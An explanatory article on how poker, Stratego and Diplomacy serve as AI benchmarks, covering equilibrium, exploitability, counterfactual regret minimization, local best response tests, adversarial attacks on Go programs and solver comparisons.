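# Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy as benchmarks for AI: what they measure

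## The games, and what it means to play them well

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use poker, Stratego and Diplomacy as benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing the scores of different systems. For much of the field's history, the best-known game benchmarks were chess and later Go, where both players see the whole position. Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy are imperfect-information games, in which a player lacks information that another player has, or the players move at the same time. A poker player cannot see an opponent's hand, a Stratego player sees enemy pieces without their ranks, and a Diplomacy player commits to orders before seeing those of six rivals.

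Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count hidden information among the characteristic features of financial markets, military conflict and negotiation. The games share this feature, which is a large part of their appeal. Whether skill in the games carries over to those settings is a harder question, and the answer depends on what a good score in the game means.

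### The three games

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is poker for two. Before each hand, one player must bet the big blind (bb) and the other the small blind, which is half as much. Each player receives two private cards. Five public cards then appear in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold, giving up the hand and the chips already in the pot; call, matching the opponent's bet; or raise by any amount up to the chips in front of them. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. In the standard research version, described in *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, so each hand is an independent sample of the same game. Unlike chess, hold'em involves chance and hidden information, though the hidden information is limited to which of 1,326 possible two-card hands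 the opponent holds.

Stratego hides far more information than poker, and the players create it themselves. Each side arranges 40 pieces on its end of the board without showing their ranks, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the 10, the highest rank, if it attacks first. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins. One side can set up its army in more than 10^33 ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 10^66, which matches the number of arrangements for both armies together. Games often run to hundreds of moves, so a player may have to keep up a bluff for a long time.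 The most successful poker methods reason over every private hand a player might hold, and Sokota and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows with the amount of hidden information. A computer can manage it for 1,326 poker hands but not for 10^33 Stratego armies.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling one of the European powers of the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Players with more centers can also keep more armies and fleets. Every turn begins with private conversations in which players can make any promise and are free to break it. All seven then write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders at the same time. According to Renegade Game Studios' rulebook, the random draw for powers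 at the start is the only element of chance.

Every unit has the same strength, so a player who meets resistance needs a second unit to help. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its unit in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich to the same place. The units bounce, so neither gets in. If the French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But an Italian attack on Marseilles from Piedmont cuts the support, and the units bounce again. Germany cannot stop France here without Italy, and Italy has no obligation to help. Unlike chess players, Diplomacy players have allies, who may change their minds. Many experiments use the no-press variant, in which players send no messages, although *No Press Diplomacy* (2019)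 notes that they can still use their orders as signals.

The survivors may also agree to a draw, and how it is scored affects what counts as good play. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common systems. Draw-size scoring splits the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each player the square of its number of centers, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors have 17, 16 and 1 centers, each gets a third of a win under draw-size scoring, but they get about 53, 47 and 0.2 percent under sum-of-squares. The smallest power therefore has a strong reason to hold out for a draw under draw-size scoring and hardly any under sum-of-squares. Under both systems the seven players' scores add up to one win, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 percent, which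 is the baseline for judging a program's score.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A player in an imperfect-information game has to act without knowing which situation it is in. An information set contains all the situations that the player cannot tell apart. In heads-up hold'em, a player who has just been dealt two cards faces an information set of 1,225 situations, one for each pair the opponent could hold from the other 50 cards. A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set, so the player cannot fold against aces and call against sevens when it cannot tell which the opponent holds.

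The need for probabilities is easiest to see in a bluff. Suppose all the public cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another 100. The opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200. The opponent can safely fold every time if the bettor never bluffs, and can profit by calling every time if the bettor bluffs too much. When exactly one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 otherwise, which averages to zero, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. The right way to play the worthless hand therefore depends on how the same player would have played the good one. Chess has no such dependence, and a player can simply pick the move that leads to the best position. Perolat and colleagues explain that this deterministic approach is unsound once information is hidden.

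Two-player hold'em and Stratego are zero-sum games, in which one side wins what the other loses. Gray and colleagues call Diplomacy a seven-player zero-sum game, which is formally right because the scores have a fixed total. But France and Italy can both gain at Germany's expense, so between any two players Diplomacy is much closer to a general-sum game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. According to an older official rulebook from Wizards of the Coast, a player needs help from others to survive but must eventually stand alone to win.

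A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game that is fair to both sides, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Anthony and colleagues also mention that equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If two players have each computed a different one, their strategies still form an equilibrium together, so a program can compute its strategy in advance without knowing its opponent. The guarantee weakens when there are more than two players.

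A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns against its best response than a player earns when both sides play an equilibrium. If *v* is that equilibrium payoff and *u*(*s*, *t*) is what strategy *s* earns against strategy *t*, both on average, then the exploitability of *s* is *v* minus the lowest value of *u*(*s*, *t*) over all *t*. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

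Rock-paper-scissors illustrates these quantities. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability one third. A player who always picks rock loses 1 point per round to the best response, paper, but averages zero against the equilibrium strategy, winning, losing and tying a third of the time each. The table gives average points per round for this player and three others.

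| Strategy | Against always-rock | Against the equilibrium player | Against its own best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Equilibrium (a third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column doesn't distinguish the four strategies. The first is misleading as a guide to which one is sound, because it ranks always-paper highest, and always-paper is exactly as exploitable as always-rock. Beating a particular opponent and being unbeatable therefore have to be measured separately. A head-to-head result, the score of one agent against another particular agent, measures the first, and exploitability measures the second. A player can do well on either while doing badly on the other. The equilibrium player, for example, can't be exploited but wins nothing on average against an opponent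 who always throws rock.

The example is extreme in one respect, because rock is part of the equilibrium mix and a player who overuses it does no worse against an equilibrium player. Poker has many bad plays that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. A poker program with low exploitability can therefore win heavily from people without studying their habits, though a program that did study them might win more.

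### Counting in big blinds

Poker players usually report results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), while researchers use thousandths of a big blind per hand, so 1 bb/100 equals 10 thousandths per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a poker program of that name, gives two reference points. A player who folds every hand loses about 750 thousandths per hand, because the players alternate between the small blind, which costs 500, and the big blind, which costs 1,000. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 thousandths, or 5 bb/100, sizable. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 5 chips a hand in a game where one hand can cost a player 20,000, so luck can easily outweigh such an edge over a short match.

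Exploitability is measured in the same units. As in rock-paper-scissors, two poker programs can be evenly matched against each other and still differ greatly in exploitability. Act1 and Slumbot finished second and third in a computer poker competition, and Moravčík and colleagues report that the two were statistically indistinguishable when they played each other, within 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand. But a technique that searches for weaknesses in a strategy, and so gives a lower bound on its exploitability, found Act1 less exploitable by 1,300 thousandths per hand, which is more than a player would lose by folding every hand.

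Many of the strong programs pursue low exploitability through self-play, in which an agent trains by playing copies of itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in finite two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play algorithms will converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced and the computer has enough capacity. Other self-play algorithms can fail to converge. If an agent starts with rock and at each step learns the best response to its latest copy, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and never settles. Over the whole cycle, however, it plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. Several methods therefore use the average of all past strategies instead of the newest one. They include counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the family of algorithms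 behind much of computer poker.

### Why researchers chose these games

These games are attractive as benchmarks partly because their rules specify exactly what a player may do and who has won, so a computer can score thousands of games without a human judge. Li and colleagues add that two-player hold'em leaves no room for collusion and produces a clear winner, which helps explain why it became the main poker testbed ahead of the versions people play more often in casinos.

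Researchers can also change the size of a game while keeping much of its character. If every bet in two-player hold'em has a fixed size, the number of decision points falls from more than 10^160 to just under 10^14. Barrage Stratego gives each side 8 pieces instead of 40. Diplomacy can be played without messages, which removes the language but keeps the alliances. Small versions allow exact calculations that are infeasible in the full game, and researchers can use them to check whether a method works as the theory predicts before trying it on a larger game.

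All three games have communities of players from beginners to champions, and some of these communities keep careful ratings. Gravon, an online platform for Stratego, uses the same rating system as the game's world championship. The popular Diplomacy website where Gray and colleagues tested their program had 901 ranked players of the no-press variant at the time. Rating a new program against such players shows how it compares with people, which a win over last year's program does not.

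A newer reason to use games is that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, now score so well on many tests people wrote for them that those tests no longer separate the best models. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) presents games as a natural testing ground for this reason. The older argument, that hidden information makes a game more like life, goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. He was fascinated by poker and thought that real life consisted of bluffing and small deceptions.

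Researchers make two claims for the games on these grounds. The first is that the games can be used to rank algorithms. Li and colleagues built OpenHoldem, a collection of test procedures, ready-made opponents and an online platform, because papers used different measures, which made their methods hard to compare. They wanted it to do for poker research what ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, did for image recognition.

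The other claim is that the games indicate a wider strategic ability. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google described Go and poker as excellent tests of long-horizon planning and reasoning when it launched Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models play against each other, in August 2025. It added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, in February 2026. Kelly justified the choice in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* by noting that people rarely make real-world decisions with the perfect information that chess players have, and Google promised objective measures of a wide range of skills. This claim is much harder for a game to support than the first, because a ranking is useful as long as the better algorithm stays ahead on problems of the same kind, while a wider ability would have to persist when the rules, payoffs and opponents change.

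## Calculating how much an agent can lose to its worst opponent

Exploitability measures an agent against its best response, the opponent that would beat it by the most, so it doesn't depend on whom the agent meets, as a head-to-head result does. Calculating it exactly requires covering every situation the game can reach, which is practical only in fairly small games. For larger ones, researchers search for an opponent that beats the agent by as much as possible. That opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response would win at least as much.

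### A worked example with three cards

Kuhn poker, a research game from 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can end the hand by also checking, or bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

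Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) set out the equilibrium strategies in *AlphaExploitem*. The second player always bets or calls with the King. With the Queen, it checks after a check and calls one bet in three. With the Jack, it folds to a bet, but after a check it bluffs one time in three. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of which lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because that player has to act first.

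Suppose now that the second player never bluffs with the Jack but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium. The first player's best response depends on its card:

- **Jack.** If the first player checks, it loses its ante to either card. If it bets, the Queen folds two times in three and calls otherwise, which averages to zero, but the King always calls and wins 2 chips. Both choices lose 1 chip on average.
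- **Queen.** The first player checks. An opponent with the Jack checks too and loses 1 chip. An opponent with the King bets, and the first player folds and loses 1 chip. The average is zero.
- **King.** The first player bets. The Jack folds, for a gain of 1 chip. The Queen folds two times in three and loses 2 chips otherwise, for an average gain of 4/3. Over both cards the average is 7/6.

Against a second player who never bluffs, the first player does better than against an equilibrium opponent only when holding the Queen. A bet from that opponent always means the King, so the first player can safely fold the Queen. An equilibrium opponent sometimes bets with the Jack as well, and the first player loses 1/3 of a chip on average with the Queen, whether calling or folding.

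| First player's card | Average result against equilibrium play | Average result against a player who never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | +7/6 | +7/6 |
| All three, equally likely | −1/18 | +1/18 |

The best response turns the first player's loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into a gain of 1/18, so never bluffing costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand. An equilibrium first player would gain none of this. It calls just often enough that the second player does equally well by bluffing or checking with the Jack, so it loses 1/18 per hand either way, and the score would not reveal the mistake however long they played. Murgoci and colleagues calculate a similar result for an even more timid player, who bets and calls only with the King. Averaged over both seats, an equilibrium player breaks even against this player, while the best response wins a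 quarter of a chip per hand.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets, so a computer can list every deterministic strategy for each player and solve the resulting table. This method fails in games only slightly larger. Leduc hold'em, another research game, has six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 information sets. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of its deterministic strategies at more than 10^86. CFR avoids listing strategies by improving play separately at each information set, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

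The algorithm starts with any strategy for each player, such as choosing every action with equal probability, and then makes many passes through the game. On each pass it first calculates regret, which is how much more an action would have earned than the current strategy did. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player may hold the Jack after the first player checks. Checking then loses 1 chip. Betting loses 2 chips if the first player calls and wins 1 otherwise, so if the first player calls half the time, it loses 1/2 chip on average. The current strategy checks half the time and bets half the time, which loses 3/4 of a chip on average, so the regret is +1/4 for betting and −1/4 for checking.

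The algorithm multiplies these numbers by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this information set, which is 1/6 here, and adds the results to a running total for each action. The regret is called "counterfactual" because this probability leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been trying to reach this information set.

Regret matching then turns the totals into a new strategy. If *R*(*a*) is the total regret for action *a*, with negative totals counted as zero, the new probability of *a* is *R*(*a*) divided by the sum of *R* over all available actions. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each available action with equal probability. In the example, only betting has positive regret, so on the second pass the player bluffs with the Jack every time.

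Bluffing every time is also a mistake. Once the first player's strategy adjusts by calling more often, bluffing loses more than it wins, its total regret falls, and the second player starts checking again. The strategies can keep swinging like this, so the last step is to average each player's strategy over all passes. In Kuhn poker, the average approaches the equilibrium, where the second player bluffs with the Jack one time in three.

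The averages work because total regret grows more slowly than the number of passes, so regret per pass shrinks toward zero. When regret per pass is small for both players, neither could have done much better by playing any single strategy throughout. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can then gain much by switching to a best response against the other's average strategy, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium.

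### The solution of limit hold'em

Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant, CFR+, to solve heads-up limit hold'em, which is two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. The largest simplified version anyone had solved before had 3.8 × 10^10.

CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, so the player returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. In ordinary CFR, an action that has looked bad for a long time builds up a large negative total, which later gains must cancel before the player tries the action again. CFR+ also goes through the whole game on every pass, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it. Compression cut the storage needed for a strategy and the regrets from 262 terabytes to 10.9. A cluster of 200 computers with 24 cores each made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, or about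 900 years of work for a single core.

The finished strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish this strategy from an exact solution. Their calculation assumes an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, using the perfect counter-strategy without error. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even after some 61 million hands, a strategy that loses one thousandth of a big blind per hand would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

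Calculating exploitability directly matters here because the theory did not fully cover the researchers' method. The standard guarantee applies to the average strategy, but they discarded the average because it was more exploitable than the strategy from the final pass. The published proof for CFR+ also had a gap, because the algorithm updates the two players in turn, which breaks a condition of the theorem linking regret to exploitability. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) supplied a new proof with the original bound. Neither problem affects the figure of 0.986, because Bowling and colleagues obtained it by computing the best response to the finished strategy, using a method they had checked on smaller games.

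The solution also shows that the dealer, who acts last in every round but the first, wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand when both sides play perfectly. Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by calling instead of raising, and in the solution the dealer does so 0.06 percent of the time.

For an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) had their near-perfect program, Cepheus, play two million hands against each of several older programs. They dealt every set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The 2009 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, compared with 22.5 for the 2008 version, even though its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441. The 2009 version used a technique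 that solves the game in separate fragments, which let it take in more detail but gave no guarantee about the strategy as a whole.

Most newer programs did better on both measures, so match results were of some use as a guide, but they were far less sensitive than exploitability calculations. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 thousandths, which is more than almost any of these programs lost to Cepheus. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, had an exploitability of 235.

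### A lower bound for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em is far too large for this calculation. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test that needs less computation, called Local Best Response (LBR). LBR plays poker against the program under test. Its one advantage over an ordinary opponent is that it can look up the probability of every action the program would take with any hand.

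At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the program raises with aces nine times in ten and with a weak hand one time in ten, a raise multiplies the odds of aces relative to the weak hand by nine. LBR can calculate these probabilities exactly because there are only 1,326 pairs to track.

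LBR then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again. Suppose nobody has bet yet in the current round. If the pot is *P*, the opponent would fold to a bet of *a* with probability *f*, and LBR would win with probability *w* after a call, then the bet is worth

*f* × *P* + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × *a*].

With a pot of 100 chips, a bet of 100, a 40 percent chance of a fold and a 30 percent chance of winning after a call, the bet's expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (60 − 70), or 34 chips. LBR would make this bet even though it usually loses when the opponent calls.

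LBR follows the rules of poker and sees only its own cards, so on average it can never win more than the best response. It can win much less because it is greedy. Against a player who always calls, the best response is to wait until all the public cards are out, then bet everything if it is more likely to win than lose. This earns 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earns only 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, even though later cards may change that chance. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it earned 49.

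Lisý and Bowling applied the test to programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In direct play, fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated any two of the top three entries of 2016. They could test the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older versions of Hyperborean. After allowing for chance, they concluded that each of the four had an exploitability above 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 750.

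All four programs were built by solving a simplified game, or "abstraction", that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. Much of their losses occurred even when LBR used only bets included in those simplified games, so the losses came mostly from grouping hands. Lisý and Bowling also tested a strategy that distinguishes every hand but plans only for pot-sized and all-in bets. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on DeepStack. The table shows LBR's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with negative numbers where LBR lost. "Full Cards" is the strategy without grouping, which played with half the usual number of chips.

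| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in, in the last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| Choose from 56 actions in every round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 | not reported |
| Choose from 56 actions in the last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |

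The results for each program vary greatly with the options given to LBR. Giving LBR more options can lower the bound, as with Hyperborean, because LBR uses them to bet too early. The largest number in each column is the most informative, since the program's true exploitability is at least that high.

A low LBR result is much harder to interpret than a high one. When LBR could use only the bet sizes that Full Cards was prepared for, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an exact best response using the same sizes would have won 90. When LBR could also use other sizes, which Full Cards had to treat as the nearest size in its own strategy, it won 2,403. Anyone who had run only the first two tests would have concluded that the strategy was very hard to exploit.

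For the same reason, two lower bounds cannot strictly rank two programs. LBR may have come closer to the best response against one than against the other. Judged by the largest bound for each program, Act1 is the least exploitable of the competition programs, even though it had narrowly lost to Slumbot. But when LBR could choose from all 56 actions in every round, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

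DeepStack is the only program in the table that LBR never beat. It works out a new strategy each time it has to act, instead of storing one for a simplified game. It runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what the hand is worth beyond them. It starts each calculation from the actual cards and bets, so it never has to treat an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the exploitability of this method is less than *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, *T* is the number of CFR passes at each decision, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants for the game. Quadrupling *T* halves the second term. To play at human speed, the real program considers only a few bet sizes, and the researchers acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

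LBR therefore tested something the theorem left open. One version targeted the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its network, and lost 602. DeepStack clearly avoids the flaws that made the older programs and Full Cards so vulnerable, but a search that plans more than one action ahead might still find other flaws.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

LBR relies on a poker rule of thumb that assumes betting stops after the next action. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced this rule with learning. If one player's strategy never changes, the other can treat that player as part of the environment and learn by trial and error. Their method trains a neural network in this way and combines it with a search through possible continuations. Like LBR, it can use the opponent's strategy to work out which hidden cards are likely.

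Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games where exact exploitability can be computed. Against a player who acts at random in Leduc hold'em, it found 86 percent of the exact value with a neural network and more than 99 percent with a table of values. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, it found 99 percent against random play, while LBR found 65 percent. Against a player who always calls, it found 69 percent, while LBR found 99 percent using its assumption that nobody will raise, which is always true of that opponent.

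In Leduc, calculating an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second, while learning one took 150 seconds. Learning is useful mainly where exact calculation is infeasible, and it works in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

Exploitability has another weakness in games such as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden and the only results are a win, draw or loss. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find a winning line.

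Their chess experiment shows how hard this can be to interpret. The learned opponent beat an early version of a chess program but not later ones. The later versions may have been harder to exploit, but the researchers suspect that their learner failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it found a reliable but rather technical exploit. It steered the program into ending the game in positions that the computer's scoring rules counted as losses for the program. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win.

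In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained their adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could consult that copy's network during its own search. Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. By exploiting the scoring rules, it won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did no search.

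The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and captured it. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 percent against the unprotected version examining 10 million positions per move.

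The adversaries that beat KataGo play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, and its wins over strong opponents did not reveal the weakness. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, which the adversaries had not trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

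KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version from May 2024, which had also trained on positions from newer adversaries. After the researchers adapted one of their adversaries to this version, the adversary won 56 percent of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The attack again relied on a ring, but a larger and more elongated one. Its success rate was lower than in the original work, so the training seems to have made attacks harder to find without removing the underlying weakness.

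### What low exploitability leaves on the table

An agent with low exploitability can't lose much, but it may win very little from a poor opponent. In *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em played twelve flawed opponents, whose exploitability ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. Its results ranged from a loss of 0.047 to a gain of 0.041 and averaged roughly zero.

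The opponents differ from the equilibrium strategy only at decisions where it mixes several actions, such as when holding the Jack in Kuhn poker. Those actions are all worth the same against an equilibrium player, so the opponents lose nothing to it by choosing differently. Cruder mistakes do lose chips. Murgoci and colleagues found that equilibrium play wins 0.66 chips per hand in Leduc poker from a player who acts at random, though the best response would win 2.38.

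People seem to make many mistakes that lose even to an opponent not chosen to exploit them. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands of limit hold'em against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 visitors who played at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half. The lowest fifth lost 225 thousandths per hand and the highest fifth lost 87. Even the highest fifth lost more than any older computer program had lost to Cepheus, including programs with an exploitability in the hundreds. Those programs' errors were mostly ones that only a specially chosen opponent could exploit.

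To win more, an agent has to depart from equilibrium play, which usually makes it exploitable. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) builds on earlier methods that limit this risk by keeping a running total of the agent's guaranteed gains. Whenever the opponent makes a mistake that loses chips against the agent's current strategy, the agent adds the guaranteed gain to the total. It switches to the best response against its model of the opponent only when the total covers the most that the switch could lose.

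The earlier methods had to start from an exact equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini allow an approximate one, and guarantee that the agent will do no worse on average than its original strategy would against its worst opponent. The strength of this guarantee depends on the original strategy's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly in full no-limit hold'em.

StratFormer and AlphaExploitem take a less cautious approach and train neural networks to recognize and respond to an opponent's habits. StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play on average, and 0.821 more against the wildest opponent. Both papers test whether their agents remain safe by playing them against an equilibrium strategy, to which StratFormer lost about 0.05. A small loss in this test is weak evidence of safety, because the Kuhn player who never bluffs with the Jack would do as well in it as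 an equilibrium player, but would lose 1/9 of a chip per hand more than necessary to an opponent who had noticed the habit.

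## Algorithm comparisons: how the choice of game changes the ranking

Researchers can also use exploitability to compare algorithms without playing them against each other. They run each algorithm on the same game for the same number of passes, or the same length of time, and compare the exploitability of the resulting strategies. They can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games, so papers tend to reuse the same few.

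Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em are the usual card games. Many papers count Leduc's two suits separately, which gives it 936 information sets instead of 288. In Goofspiel, both players hold cards numbered from 1 upward and bid one at the same time for each prize, which goes to the higher bid. In Liar's Dice, players roll in secret and take turns making ever higher claims about how many dice show a given face, until one calls the other a liar. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. Dark Hex likewise hides each player's pieces from the other in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board.

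### Discounting and prediction

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, ran several versions of CFR on 18 two-player zero-sum games, three of them forms of poker. The versions differ in how they treat old and new regrets.

Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks the old totals on every pass, so mistakes from the first passes, when both players chose almost at random, lose their influence. With the usual settings, pass *t* multiplies positive totals by *t*^1.5/(*t*^1.5 + 1) and negative totals by one half. The multiplier for positive totals is 0.97 on the tenth pass and 0.999 on the hundredth, so later passes hardly shrink them. Negative totals keep halving, so an action that once looked bad can recover quickly.

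Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) keeps regret totals as CFR+ does, but before choosing a strategy it predicts the next regrets, assuming they will be the same as on the last pass. Suppose the totals are 2 for betting and 3 for checking, and the last pass contributed +1 to betting and −1 to checking. CFR+ would bet two times in five. PCFR+ counts the last regrets again, which gives 3 and 2, and bets three times in five. It then discards the prediction and adds only the actual regrets to its totals.

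Farina and colleagues prove that total regret at a decision point is at most the square root of twice the sum of the squared errors in these guesses. Regret therefore almost stops growing if play settles down and the guesses become accurate, but if they stay poor, the bound is no better in the long run than the one for ordinary CFR.

On Battleship and a pursuit game, PCFR+'s guesses became accurate very early. After 500 passes it was between a thousand and a million times closer to equilibrium than the other algorithms, and after 2,000 passes about ten billion times closer. In Goofspiel it was three to ten times closer. The order was reversed in poker, where DCFR was fastest on Leduc and on an endgame from Libratus's no-limit match against professionals, while PCFR+ did little or no better than CFR+. Outside poker, DCFR was usually slower than CFR+. There were two exceptions to this difference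 between poker and other games: PCFR+ won on Kuhn poker, which is very shallow, and roughly tied with DCFR on Liar's Dice.

Someone who tested only on Leduc and the endgame would have concluded that discounting was the better idea and that prediction added little. Farina and colleagues therefore warn against testing on poker alone. The effect of how the strategies were averaged also depended on the game. Giving later passes more weight than usual helped CFR+ in poker, enough to put it slightly ahead of PCFR+ on Leduc and the endgame. It made CFR+ worse in every other game except Liar's Dice.

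Later results do not fit the rule these results suggest, which is to use DCFR for poker and PCFR+ for everything else. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran such solvers for 512 passes on board games with millions of information sets. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying again. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a point, where a win is worth 1 point. It includes fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

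| Algorithm | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 102 | 287 | 193 |
| CFR | 10.8 | 16.2 | 29.6 |
| CFR+ | 1.6 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| DCFR | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| PCFR+ | 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

DCFR did best in both forms of phantom tic-tac-toe, neither of which has any betting, and PCFR+ did best in abrupt Dark Hex. Ordinary Dark Hex on the same board does not separate the algorithms, because the first player has a strategy that always wins and every solver found it. The ranking may also depend on when the runs stop. Farina and colleagues suggested that DCFR might lead early and PCFR+ overtake it later, and 512 passes is fairly early.

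Fictitious play came last on all three games and ordinary CFR next to last, each by a wide margin. The three best algorithms were closer together, and their order changed with the game.

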